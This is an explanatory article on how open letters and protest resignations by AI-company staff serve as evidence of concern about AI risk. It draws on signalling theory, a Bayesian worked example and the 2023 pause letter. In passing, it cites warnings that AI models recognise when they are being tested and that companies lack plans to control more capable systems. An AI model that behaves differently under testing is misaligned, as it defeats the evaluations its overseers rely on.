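# Signed AI risk statements and costly refusal as evidence of concern

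## Two ways of warning about AI, and what each costs

Since 2023, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public about its dangers mainly by signing joint statements and by quitting their jobs. A prominent example of each came in 2026. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

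The fear behind both acts is that AI systems will become too capable for people to control. It centers on the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. The July signers wrote that these companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

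Legislators and the public cannot easily check such claims, because much of the evidence is inside the companies, in unreleased models and internal test results. They therefore judge a warning partly by the people who give it, including what those people gave up to do so.

### Signed statements and costly refusals

A signed statement, or open letter, is a public text that people add their names to. These texts tend to be short because each additional claim gives someone a reason not to sign. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, makes a single request.

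A costly refusal means resigning, declining work, or giving up pay or company shares because of a stated concern. The concern has to be stated because people leave technology companies all the time, for better pay or out of boredom. Someone who leaves in alarm without saying why may give up a lot, but the public learns nothing from it.

Either act can take up a person's time, harm their reputation and their relations with an employer, and lose them salary, unvested equity (company shares that the employee has not yet earned), future jobs and access to information. The size of these losses varies a great deal. Signing takes a few minutes, though drafting the text and collecting the names may take weeks. Colleagues may think a signer alarmist, and the signer's name stays on the warning even if it later looks mistaken. In a workplace where most people share the concern, however, signing may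 improve the signer's reputation. A manager may see signing as disloyalty and say nothing, but remember it when deciding promotions. The signer continues to receive salary and shares unless the employer retaliates.

People who resign lose their salary until they find another job. Damage to future job prospects is hard to document for signers or resigners, because employers who reject a candidate seldom give a signature or a public resignation as the reason. Resigning also cuts off access to information, a loss that is easier to overlook. Researchers who leave no longer see new models before release or hear what managers say about them, so their later warnings rely on increasingly outdated knowledge. They also lose the chance to argue for caution from inside. Some worried employees stay to keep that chance, so staying does not necessarily mean they are unconcerned.

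### Vesting and non-disparagement agreements

For many employees of AI companies, the largest of these costs is equity. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Equity (Stock)* (2024) defines equity-based compensation as pay based on the value of specified stock, generally the employer's own. One common form is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes in advance. If the company sets the price at $3 and the share is later worth $80, the option is worth $77. Another is the restricted stock unit. *Restricted stock units (RSU)* (Friesen, 2026) describes it as an employer's promise to give an employee shares, or their cash value, once the employee has met certain conditions. Usually the condition is to stay for a set period.

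Vesting is how promised shares become the employee's own. It normally happens in instalments, and only while the person works for the company. Many schedules begin with a "cliff", a minimum stay before any shares vest. According to Holloway's *Definition of vesting*, a person who quits immediately gets no equity, while one who stays for years gets most or all of it.

Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years. She gets none if she leaves before the one-year "cliff", when 1,200 shares vest at once. Another 100 vest each month after that. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 2,400 shares and forfeits 2,400. The forfeited shares are worth $120,000 at $50 a share, or $1.2 million if the price has risen to $500. The shares she keeps don't count toward the cost of leaving, however much they are worth. A headline about a departing employee's fortune may therefore describe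 what the employee kept rather than what they gave up.

The date of a resignation can matter as much as the size of the grant. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, when employees had to stay six for their stock to vest. These minimum periods have also been getting shorter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) gives twelve months as the industry standard. OpenAI cut its minimum to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping it altogether. The company said it wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also means that a recent recruit who resigns on principle may now keep some shares, where earlier recruits would have left with none, but they still lose the shares that haven't vested.

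A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a former employee promises not to criticise the company. Companies often include one in a severance package, the terms they offer to a departing employee. IRMI's *nondisparagement clause* notes that the wording frequently sets no time limit, and that some agreements also bind the employer. Under such a contract, a person who gives up little by leaving may still lose a lot by saying why. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Where agreements of this kind are in force, silence after a departure is poor evidence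 that the person had no complaint.

### When signing is costly and leaving is cheap

On average, resigning probably involves more sacrifice than signing a statement, but the exceptions are large enough to mislead anyone who relies on that pattern.

Signing a statement puts a junior employee's career at some risk if their manager opposes it or their company's leaders have attacked it. The risk is much smaller when the leaders have signed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI are among the leading names on *Pacing the Frontier*, so employees of those companies who signed were publicly agreeing with some of their most senior colleagues. Employees at such companies may even feel more awkward refusing to sign than signing.

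Resigning can cost almost nothing. A person close to retirement gives up little future salary. A person who moves to a rival may give up none, since a rival that wants a researcher badly enough can match the old pay and replace the forfeited shares. A rich person's daily life may not change after a loss that would ruin a colleague.

That last group grew abruptly on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Its employees held equity worth close to $250 billion at the listing price, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The company had about 5,300 employees, so the average was more than $40 million each, in line with the figure in Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. A typical holding is probably nearer to $10 million, since an outside estimate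 that Cameron cites puts up to 2,800 people above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. These are estimates of wealth on paper, and the share that has vested will vary from person to person. Still, many people at Anthropic could now stop working for good, and Palazzolo raised the possibility that they would on the day of the listing, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. If some of them do leave and cite the dangers of AI, an observer will need to know what they gave up before treating their departure as strong evidence of concern.

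Rich former employees face a cost that poorer ones don't, because criticising the company can lower the value of their shares. If criticism from someone with $10 million in vested shares lowers the share price by 1 percent, that person loses $100,000. It is unclear whether warnings about AI lower the value of AI companies, and some critics suspect they raise it.

The two categories classify acts, so the same person can do both. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a list of the July signers, copied on the day of publication. The list includes Coxon, as well as Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and signed as an employee of Anthropic.

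Some acts fall between the two kinds. Signing anonymously shields the signer from most of the consequences, but it also prevents readers from checking who signed. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, nearly one in four, and their entries give little beyond an employer. Some of them presumably expected trouble at work, while others may simply dislike publicity, and readers can't tell from the list which are which. A pledge to refuse work is another mixed form. In 1985–86 thousands of physicists and other scientists pledged in writing not to seek or accept money for research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme. Signers of such a pledge give up almost nothing on the day they sign. The sacrifice comes later, if someone offers them the work, and those who would never have received an offer give up nothing.

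### Sincerity and accuracy

Evidence that a speaker believes a warning is easily mistaken for evidence that the warning is true. Someone who gives up ten million dollars to warn of a catastrophe very likely means it. But people have sold their houses because they believed prophecies that failed, and nobody treats those sales as evidence for the prophecies. Equally, an executive may sign a statement only to look responsible, or to invite rules that would burden smaller competitors, and the statement may still be correct.

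A researcher's sincere belief is some evidence about the world if the researcher has seen things that the public has not. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researcher saw and how good their judgement is, neither of which can be inferred from a sacrifice. If a security guard and a chief scientist resign in protest from the same company and give up equally much, they may be equally sincere, but their views on whether anyone can control an advanced AI system do not deserve equal weight.

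Accuracy is also hard to settle because many of the warnings are about probabilities. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and ten years pass without one, the estimate may still have been good. Observers can more easily check the factual claims that accompany a warning, because those are already true or false. Examples include claims that models recognise when someone is testing them, or that a company has no worked-out plan for controlling systems more capable than people.

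A larger audience does not make a warning more credible. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views, compared with roughly one million for a similar, earlier resignation in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Drawing on work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how beliefs spread, Lichtenberg points out that repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether or not it is true.

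### Three questions and a scale of official response

Which has influenced policymakers more since 2023, signed statements or costly refusals? How do observers decide whether a warning is sincere? Does each statement become less informative as more are issued?

To answer the question about policymakers one needs some way of comparing a senator's remark with a statute. A four-step scale of official response will do:

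1. Public mention: an official refers to the warning in a speech, interview or press release.
2. Meeting or hearing: officials meet the people who gave the warning, or a legislature takes evidence on it.
3. Bill or formal inquiry: a legislator introduces a bill, or a public body opens an investigation.
4. Law or binding rule: a legislature or regulator imposes a requirement that has legal force.

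An example of the lowest step is Rep. Josh Gottheimer's press release of 4 August 2026, headed *STATEMENT*, which declared his support for the July statement (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026). Each case is assigned the highest step that can be traced to it, for example because officials cite the warning or adopt its proposal. An official act does not count just because it came afterwards. By September 2026, as Lichtenberg notes, large majorities of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and politicians had reasons unrelated to any resignation to speak against AI companies.

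The steps rank responses by formality, which is not quite the same as importance, since a well-timed hearing may change more than a narrow rule. The scale also leaves out voluntary company actions, such as OpenAI's promise to release former staff from non-disparagement terms, which *OpenAI fallout* discusses.

The main cases run from March 2023 to September 2026. NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026) dates Mrinank Sharma's resignation to February 2026, and an unsigned article, *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*, places Zoë Hitzig's in the same week.

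| Date | Act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development | Signed statement |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | Resignation |
| May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Signed statement |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Resignations |
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | Signed statement, partly anonymous |
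| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Signed statement |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Signed statement |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic (9 February); Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI | Resignations |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Signed statement, partly anonymous |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Resignation |

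## What an observer can learn from a signature or a resignation

An official who reads a warning about AI has to infer how worried its author is from what the author says and does. Economists call such statements and actions signals, and have studied them since the early 1970s, largely in job markets and diplomacy. They have found that a statement can be informative even when making it requires no sacrifice, and that a large sacrifice can reveal very little about the person who makes it.

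### When words alone inform

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody, and that nobody can check. Signing an open letter is close to cheap talk when the signer's managers approve of the letter.

Such messages can still be believable, because the speaker usually cares what the listener does next. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company that must place a recruit, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one, the company can simply ask her, because lying would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, Sally wants it whatever her ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim to be able. Farrell and Rabin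 call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

The same test applies to people who sign warnings. An engineer who likes her work and holds shares in her employer has little reason to ask for rules that would slow the company down, unless she thinks the danger is real. An executive whose firm could afford the cost of regulation more easily than its rivals might ask for those rules even if he doesn't think so. An official therefore learns more from the engineer's signature than from the executive's, even when both sign the same statement.

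The interests of speaker and listener often overlap without matching. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The closer their preferences, the more the speaker can convey.

*Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) describes a standard version of the model. Suppose a researcher's private estimate of the danger lies anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and the researcher always wants the official to respond as if it were one point higher. The official can't take an exact figure at face value, because the researcher would add a point. Subtracting a point doesn't help, because the researcher would then add two. The researcher can credibly send only two messages, "low" for estimates below 3 and "high" for the rest.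 The official responds to each with the middle of its range, 1.5 for "low" and 6.5 for "high". A researcher whose estimate is exactly 3 would like a response of 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. Everyone below 3 does better by saying "low" and everyone above 3 by saying "high", so nobody gains by lying.

If the researcher wants to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, an official can learn nothing from the researcher's words. If the exaggeration is less than about 0.8 points, the researcher can communicate three or more levels of concern. An official who thinks signers want somewhat stricter rules than the facts justify can therefore still learn whether they are a little worried or very worried. Signers gain nothing by using stronger adjectives, since the official responds at 6.5 to anything that means "high".

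The theory always allows an outcome in which the listener ignores cheap talk and the speaker may as well say anything. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome babbling and think it absurd among people who share a language. Real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Speakers also seem to lie less than the theory assumes. When de Haan and colleagues ran the game in a laboratory, cheap talk carried more information than in the most informative outcome of Crawford and Sobel's model, and a model in which people dislike lying fitted the results best.

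### Why a large cost is not enough

When every speaker has a reason to make the same claim, listeners look for a signal that is harder to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when such a signal is informative, using education as the example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but can see how much education, *y*, each has acquired. That education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

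Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else, and that *y* of education costs less productive workers *y* and more productive workers *y*/2. The less productive forgo the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. The more productive acquire it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If education instead costs both groups *y*, the less productive still forgo it only if the threshold is above 1, but the more productive acquire it only if the threshold is below 1. No threshold meets both conditions, so employers can't infer productivity from education, however expensive it is.

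How much money someone gives up by resigning matters less than whether an unconcerned person would have been more reluctant to give it up. An unconcerned person often would be, because people who fear that their work may contribute to a catastrophe find it unpleasant to stay. Imagine an engineer who forfeits $1.2 million in unvested shares by leaving. If escaping that discomfort is worth $1.5 million to her, she leaves, while an unconcerned colleague with the same shares has no reason to. If a rival company then offers to replace the lost shares for both of them, both may leave. Each would still forfeit $1.2 million from the old employer, but an observer could no longer tell from that loss which of them was concerned.

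Any threshold between 1 and 2 works in Spence's example, so how much education counts as proof is partly a matter of convention. A higher threshold hurts the productive workers, who need more education to get the same wage. Similarly, the public could come to believe warnings only from people who give up a fortune, and a worried junior employee with few shares would then have no way to be believed.

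Economists call a sacrifice "burned money" if it is equally large for everyone who makes it. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) added such sacrifices to Crawford and Sobel's model. A researcher who publicly gave away $100,000 to emphasize a warning would be burning money in roughly this sense. The gift seems to fail Spence's test, but it can still inform observers if people who know more alarming things gain more from being believed.

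Burning money is a wasteful way to communicate, though. In the example with estimates from 0 to 10, the researcher can reveal the exact estimate by burning twice that many units of payoff. A researcher whose estimate is 10 burns 20 units and comes out ahead, because being ignored would have meant a loss of 35 units. One whose estimate is 5 burns 10 units to get the response that an official with no information would have chosen anyway. Participants in de Haan and colleagues' experiment mostly relied on words, and burned more money only as the two sides' interests diverged.

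Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, corrected an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proved two results that bear on small sacrifices. First, except in cases of an exact tie, being able to burn money doesn't make a speaker's words influential if the listener would otherwise ignore them, so the listener can learn only from the money burned. Second, when the speaker can burn only a little, the outcome stays close to that of cheap talk. Signing a letter takes only a few minutes, so it should do very little to persuade a suspicious official.

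### Costs that come later

The penalty for sending a signal may come long after the act. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which national leaders show that they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their own hands with a public threat, which hurts them only if they back down and their own public punishes them for it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not hold in every real case.

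Forfeited shares are a sunk cost, whereas a signature constrains what the signer can do later, but only weakly. A chief executive who signs a warning and then lobbies against regulation may look like a hypocrite, if anyone notices. The July 2026 statement commits its signers to nothing, so it is hard to say what would count as backing down. The physicists who pledged in the 1980s to refuse missile-defence money constrained themselves more, because anyone could later check whether they had taken it.

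In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what happens afterwards. Combining these differences gives four types. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The third column of the table gives examples from their report, and the last column gives rough counterparts for individual workers.

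| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example for AI governance | Counterpart for an AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after backing down | Public commitment to test models | Public pledge to refuse certain work |
| Sunk | At once, whatever follows | Large investment in testing facilities | Forfeiting unvested shares |
| Installment | Later, whatever follows | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres | Years of lower pay in a new job |
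| Reducible | At once, but the sender can recover it | Investment in more interpretable models | Retraining for AI policy, which pays off if the person then works in it |

The report was mainly about how governments and companies can show their intentions to one another. One of its three case studies covered companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product, and the authors interpreted this as a signal of restraint that worked through installment costs. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

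Spence's condition makes that interpretation less secure. A company that feared a race would have accepted the lost revenue, but a company with an unfinished product would also have waited, and would have lost little by it. Outsiders had few ways to tell the two apart. CSET itself cautioned that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Its definition of a costly signal also fits promises better than warnings, because it centres on what the sender loses by breaking its word, and a researcher who says that AI is dangerous has made no promise.

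### A worked example

Probability offers a way to put signatures and resignations on the same footing. The likelihood ratio of an act is how many times more probable the act is if the person is gravely concerned than if not. To update an estimate, an observer converts it into odds and multiplies:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that a given researcher is gravely concerned, which means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Concerned researchers sign a particular statement with probability 0.6 and unconcerned ones with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio for signing is 3. Concerned researchers quit at a loss, citing the danger, with probability 0.02 and unconcerned ones with probability 0.0005, so the likelihood ratio for quitting this way is 40.

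| What the observer sees | Probability if concerned | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Does not sign | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Quits at a loss | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Does not quit | 0.98 | 0.9995 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

A resignation is far stronger evidence of concern than a signature, because unconcerned people almost never resign. Concerned people seldom resign either, so an observer learns almost nothing about those who stay. A missing signature, by contrast, lowers the estimated probability that someone is concerned from 0.30 to 0.18.

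This difference matters more when the question is about a whole company. Suppose 1,000 researchers work there and 300 of them are gravely concerned. About 320 will sign, including 180 of the concerned and 140 of the rest. An observer who knows the two signing probabilities can estimate the share of concerned staff from that count, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The same company would produce about six resignations. Chance alone could easily make that two or eleven, so an estimate based on resignations has a margin of about 26 points.

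An observer can therefore learn a lot about a few people from resignations, and can learn something about a workforce from signatures if they know how readily unconcerned people sign. If social pressure raises unconcerned people's probability of signing from 0.2 to 0.3, the same 320 signatures imply that only about 7 percent of staff are gravely concerned, rather than 30 percent.

### Counting a crowd

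*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) examines how a leader should interpret the size of a crowd. In the model, extremists take part whatever they know, because they want to push the leader their way, and moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home. Only moderates who care enough to act reveal anything, so the leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. On this view, a signature from an engineer with no history of activism should count for more than one from a person who has signed every previous letter.

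*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) treats petitions and protests as informal elections, whose outcome depends on what the audience infers from turnout rather than on a fixed voting rule. Participation has a cost, which is negative for people who enjoy it. People with very low costs join whatever they know, and those with high costs never join. The people in between join only if their private information favours the cause, so only they make turnout higher when the cause is right.

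The effect can be small. Suppose that 70 percent of people would receive a worrying signal if AI were dangerous and 30 percent if it were not, and that a fifth of people are in the middle group. Turnout would then differ by only 8 points (a fifth of 40) between a dangerous world and a safe one. An unpredictable number of committed activists could easily hide that difference. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that once such noise passes a certain level, the petition cannot convey any information.

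They also find that a policymaker whose preferences differ too much from the citizens' learns nothing from turnout if taking part is no burden, but that a burden can make participation credible. A statement that is slightly risky to sign may therefore persuade a sceptical official more than one that carries no risk, even if fewer people sign it. *Slacktivism* (Ginzburg, 2019) models online petitions that take little effort to sign, and shows that even a very large population can still fail to pool what its members know if each of them knows too little.

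Signers also influence one another. They attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so if one has misjudged the danger, others have probably misjudged it in the same direction. When *n* people are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the average of their opinions is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

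Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people in one neighbourhood. With *r* = 0.1, 100 signers count as about 9 independent ones, 1,000 count as about 10, and no number of signers can count as more than 10. The result is sensitive to *r*, which is a guess here. With *r* = 0.01, 1,000 signers would count as about 91.

Correlation can damage the estimate of a workforce's concern in the same way. If a chief executive's endorsement sways everyone's decision to sign, and this produces a correlation of 0.1 between employees' decisions, the margin of error in the company of 1,000 grows from 7 points to nearly 70, which makes the count almost worthless as a survey. But contact between signers is not always harmful. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, model people who share information within their social groups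 before acting, and find that sharing can help a protest convey what its members know. Colleagues who compare what they have seen of a new model may each sign on better grounds than they would have alone, but a signature adds little evidence if the person signed because their colleagues had.

### Other motives and hidden costs

The ratio of 40 for resignations depends on a probability of only 0.0005 that an unconcerned person quits at a loss and blames the danger. A burnt-out researcher may prefer a principled explanation for leaving to an embarrassing one. Someone with an offer from a rival, or plans for a book, may gain from the attention. If such motives raise the probability to 0.005, still only one in two hundred, the ratio falls to 4 and the estimate after a resignation drops from 0.94 to 0.63. The same absolute increase in the probability that an unconcerned person signs would leave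 the estimate for a signer at 0.56.

These motives may also grow stronger with time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists problems with companies' signals of good intent, including that they are easy to fake and that their meaning shifts as incentives change. Individuals' signals have the same problems. After a resignation has drawn as much attention as Coxon's did, the next one is a little more likely to come from someone who wants an audience.

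Observers often can't see what a resignation cost, either. They may not know how many shares had vested, whether a new employer has replaced the rest, or how close the person was to being dismissed. They can then judge only that the person quit and cited the danger, which unconcerned people do more often than they quit at a large cost, because it can cost nothing. If concerned researchers do this with probability 0.03 and unconcerned ones with probability 0.01, the ratio is 3, and the resignation is no stronger as evidence than a signature. Checkable details, such as those Coxon gave about his vesting, are therefore valuable.

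People who quit are also a poor sample of their colleagues. They tend to be more worried, richer or more willing to fall out with an employer, and the public hears only of those who choose to speak. If only one in twenty of a company's 5,000 researchers were gravely concerned, the original numbers would still imply about seven resignations at a loss, two of them by people who were not gravely concerned. If three in ten were concerned, there would be about 32. A newspaper reader who has heard of three such departures, and doesn't know how many others there were, can't tell which of these companies they came from.

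Multiplying the ratios for several acts by one person carries a similar risk, because the product is valid only if the acts are independent once the person's level of concern is known. For someone who signs and later quits at a loss, multiplying gives a ratio of 3 × 40 = 120 and an estimate of 0.98. But a taste for publicity makes both acts more likely, as does having friends who admire both, so the second act usually adds less than its own ratio implies.

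## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer. If companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The institute also sought lasting legal changes, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm from AI and public money for safety research.

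The letter's reasons for a pause ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the "loss of control of our civilization". Someone worried about any one of these had a reason to sign, though they could also find plenty in the text to disagree with. Staff at the Future of Life Institute consulted researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell while drafting the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

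Signing meant filling in a web form. Very few companies would have had to pause their work, so most signers were asking others to make a sacrifice.

### The count and the false names

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when press coverage began on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. Two MIT students who studied the signers that spring put the number above 50,000, but the institute said in September that it was more than 30,000, and its website has since shown 31,810. The students' figure may include names that the institute had not yet checked.

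Some of the early signatures were fake. Before the institute lifted its press embargo, Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's officers, told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also reports fake signatures for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up with vetting, and said it had directly verified the people near the top.

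An unchecked name is almost no evidence of concern, because a prankster could have added it. Altman's false signature was the most misleading, because for a time readers of the list could believe that a chief executive had asked his own company to stop training its next model, which would have been strong evidence of concern. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list.

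### The researchers whose work the institute cited

The institute cited twelve works to support the letter's opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Reuters reported on 31 March that four of the cited researchers had objected within days of the letter. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and favoured the priorities of the institute's supporters over harms that were already happening. She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied in its FAQs that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy.

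The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing a researcher implies only that the work supports the sentence it is cited for. Even by that standard, Dori-Hacohen's paper was an awkward choice, because the letter's sentence was about human-competitive systems and her point was that AI can be dangerous without being human-competitive. Dan Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited, stood by it.

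The four disagreed with the institute about which dangers of AI deserved attention and resented appearing to support its view, but none of them said that AI is harmless.

### Musk and others with interests at stake

Musk was the most famous signer and had the most obvious conflict of interest. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and given it more money than any other early donor, then left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, he registered a company in Nevada with himself as sole director, according to the filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. He had also bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, Khaleej Times reported, citing Insider. By July, Fortune (2023) had covered the launch of the company, xAI.

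A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have held back this company, which had no model near that level, but it would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while Musk caught up. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, about seven months after the letter, and the model scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the company's own tests. Musk therefore never broke the letter's terms. The critical blog post *Grok This* concedes this, but says the launch made nonsense of the letter's intent.

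Musk's signature fits self-interest as well as it fits fear, so it is weak evidence that he was concerned. He may still have meant it, since he had spoken about runaway AI for years. In June 2023 he told a conference in France that he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause but had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not aimed at one company, but the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

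Musk's signature came up in court in April 2026, when he was suing OpenAI, seeking changes to its governance and, as the Miami Herald reported, $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from advanced AI as OpenAI's leaders were, and did not address its dangers, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The lawyer asked why Musk had not disclosed his new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That report places the signature shortly before the company's incorporation, but the Nevada filing predates the letter. Musk's description was accurate, because signing the letter did not commit him to anything.

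Other signers stood to lose from a pause. The Decoder found three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind on the list, along with business leaders such as Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI. A pause would have interrupted some of DeepMind's most important work, so the three researchers' signatures were better evidence of concern than Musk's, though far fewer newspaper readers would have recognised their names.

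### What the signers meant

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with publicly available addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, asking for a half-hour conversation and offering a written questionnaire to people without the time. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke to 21 signers in person. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

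Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli neither expected nor hoped for a pause, and doubted that any signer expected one. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it wise to give everyone "a chance to breathe a bit", but he and the others who wanted the pause had little confidence that it would happen.

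The signatories wanted attention. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious despite competition. Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Many wanted the public to notice. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names on the list would bring publicity, which is a sensible reason to sign, but it means he signed partly because of who else had signed.

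Few of the respondents shared the institute's focus on catastrophe. James Koppel did, and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humanity. A large majority did not expect an apocalypse. What they feared included:

- systems that their own makers cannot explain or reliably direct
- propaganda, phishing and voice-cloning scams
- people's emotional attachment to chatbots
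- military use
- job losses, which most interviewees mentioned
- the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies.

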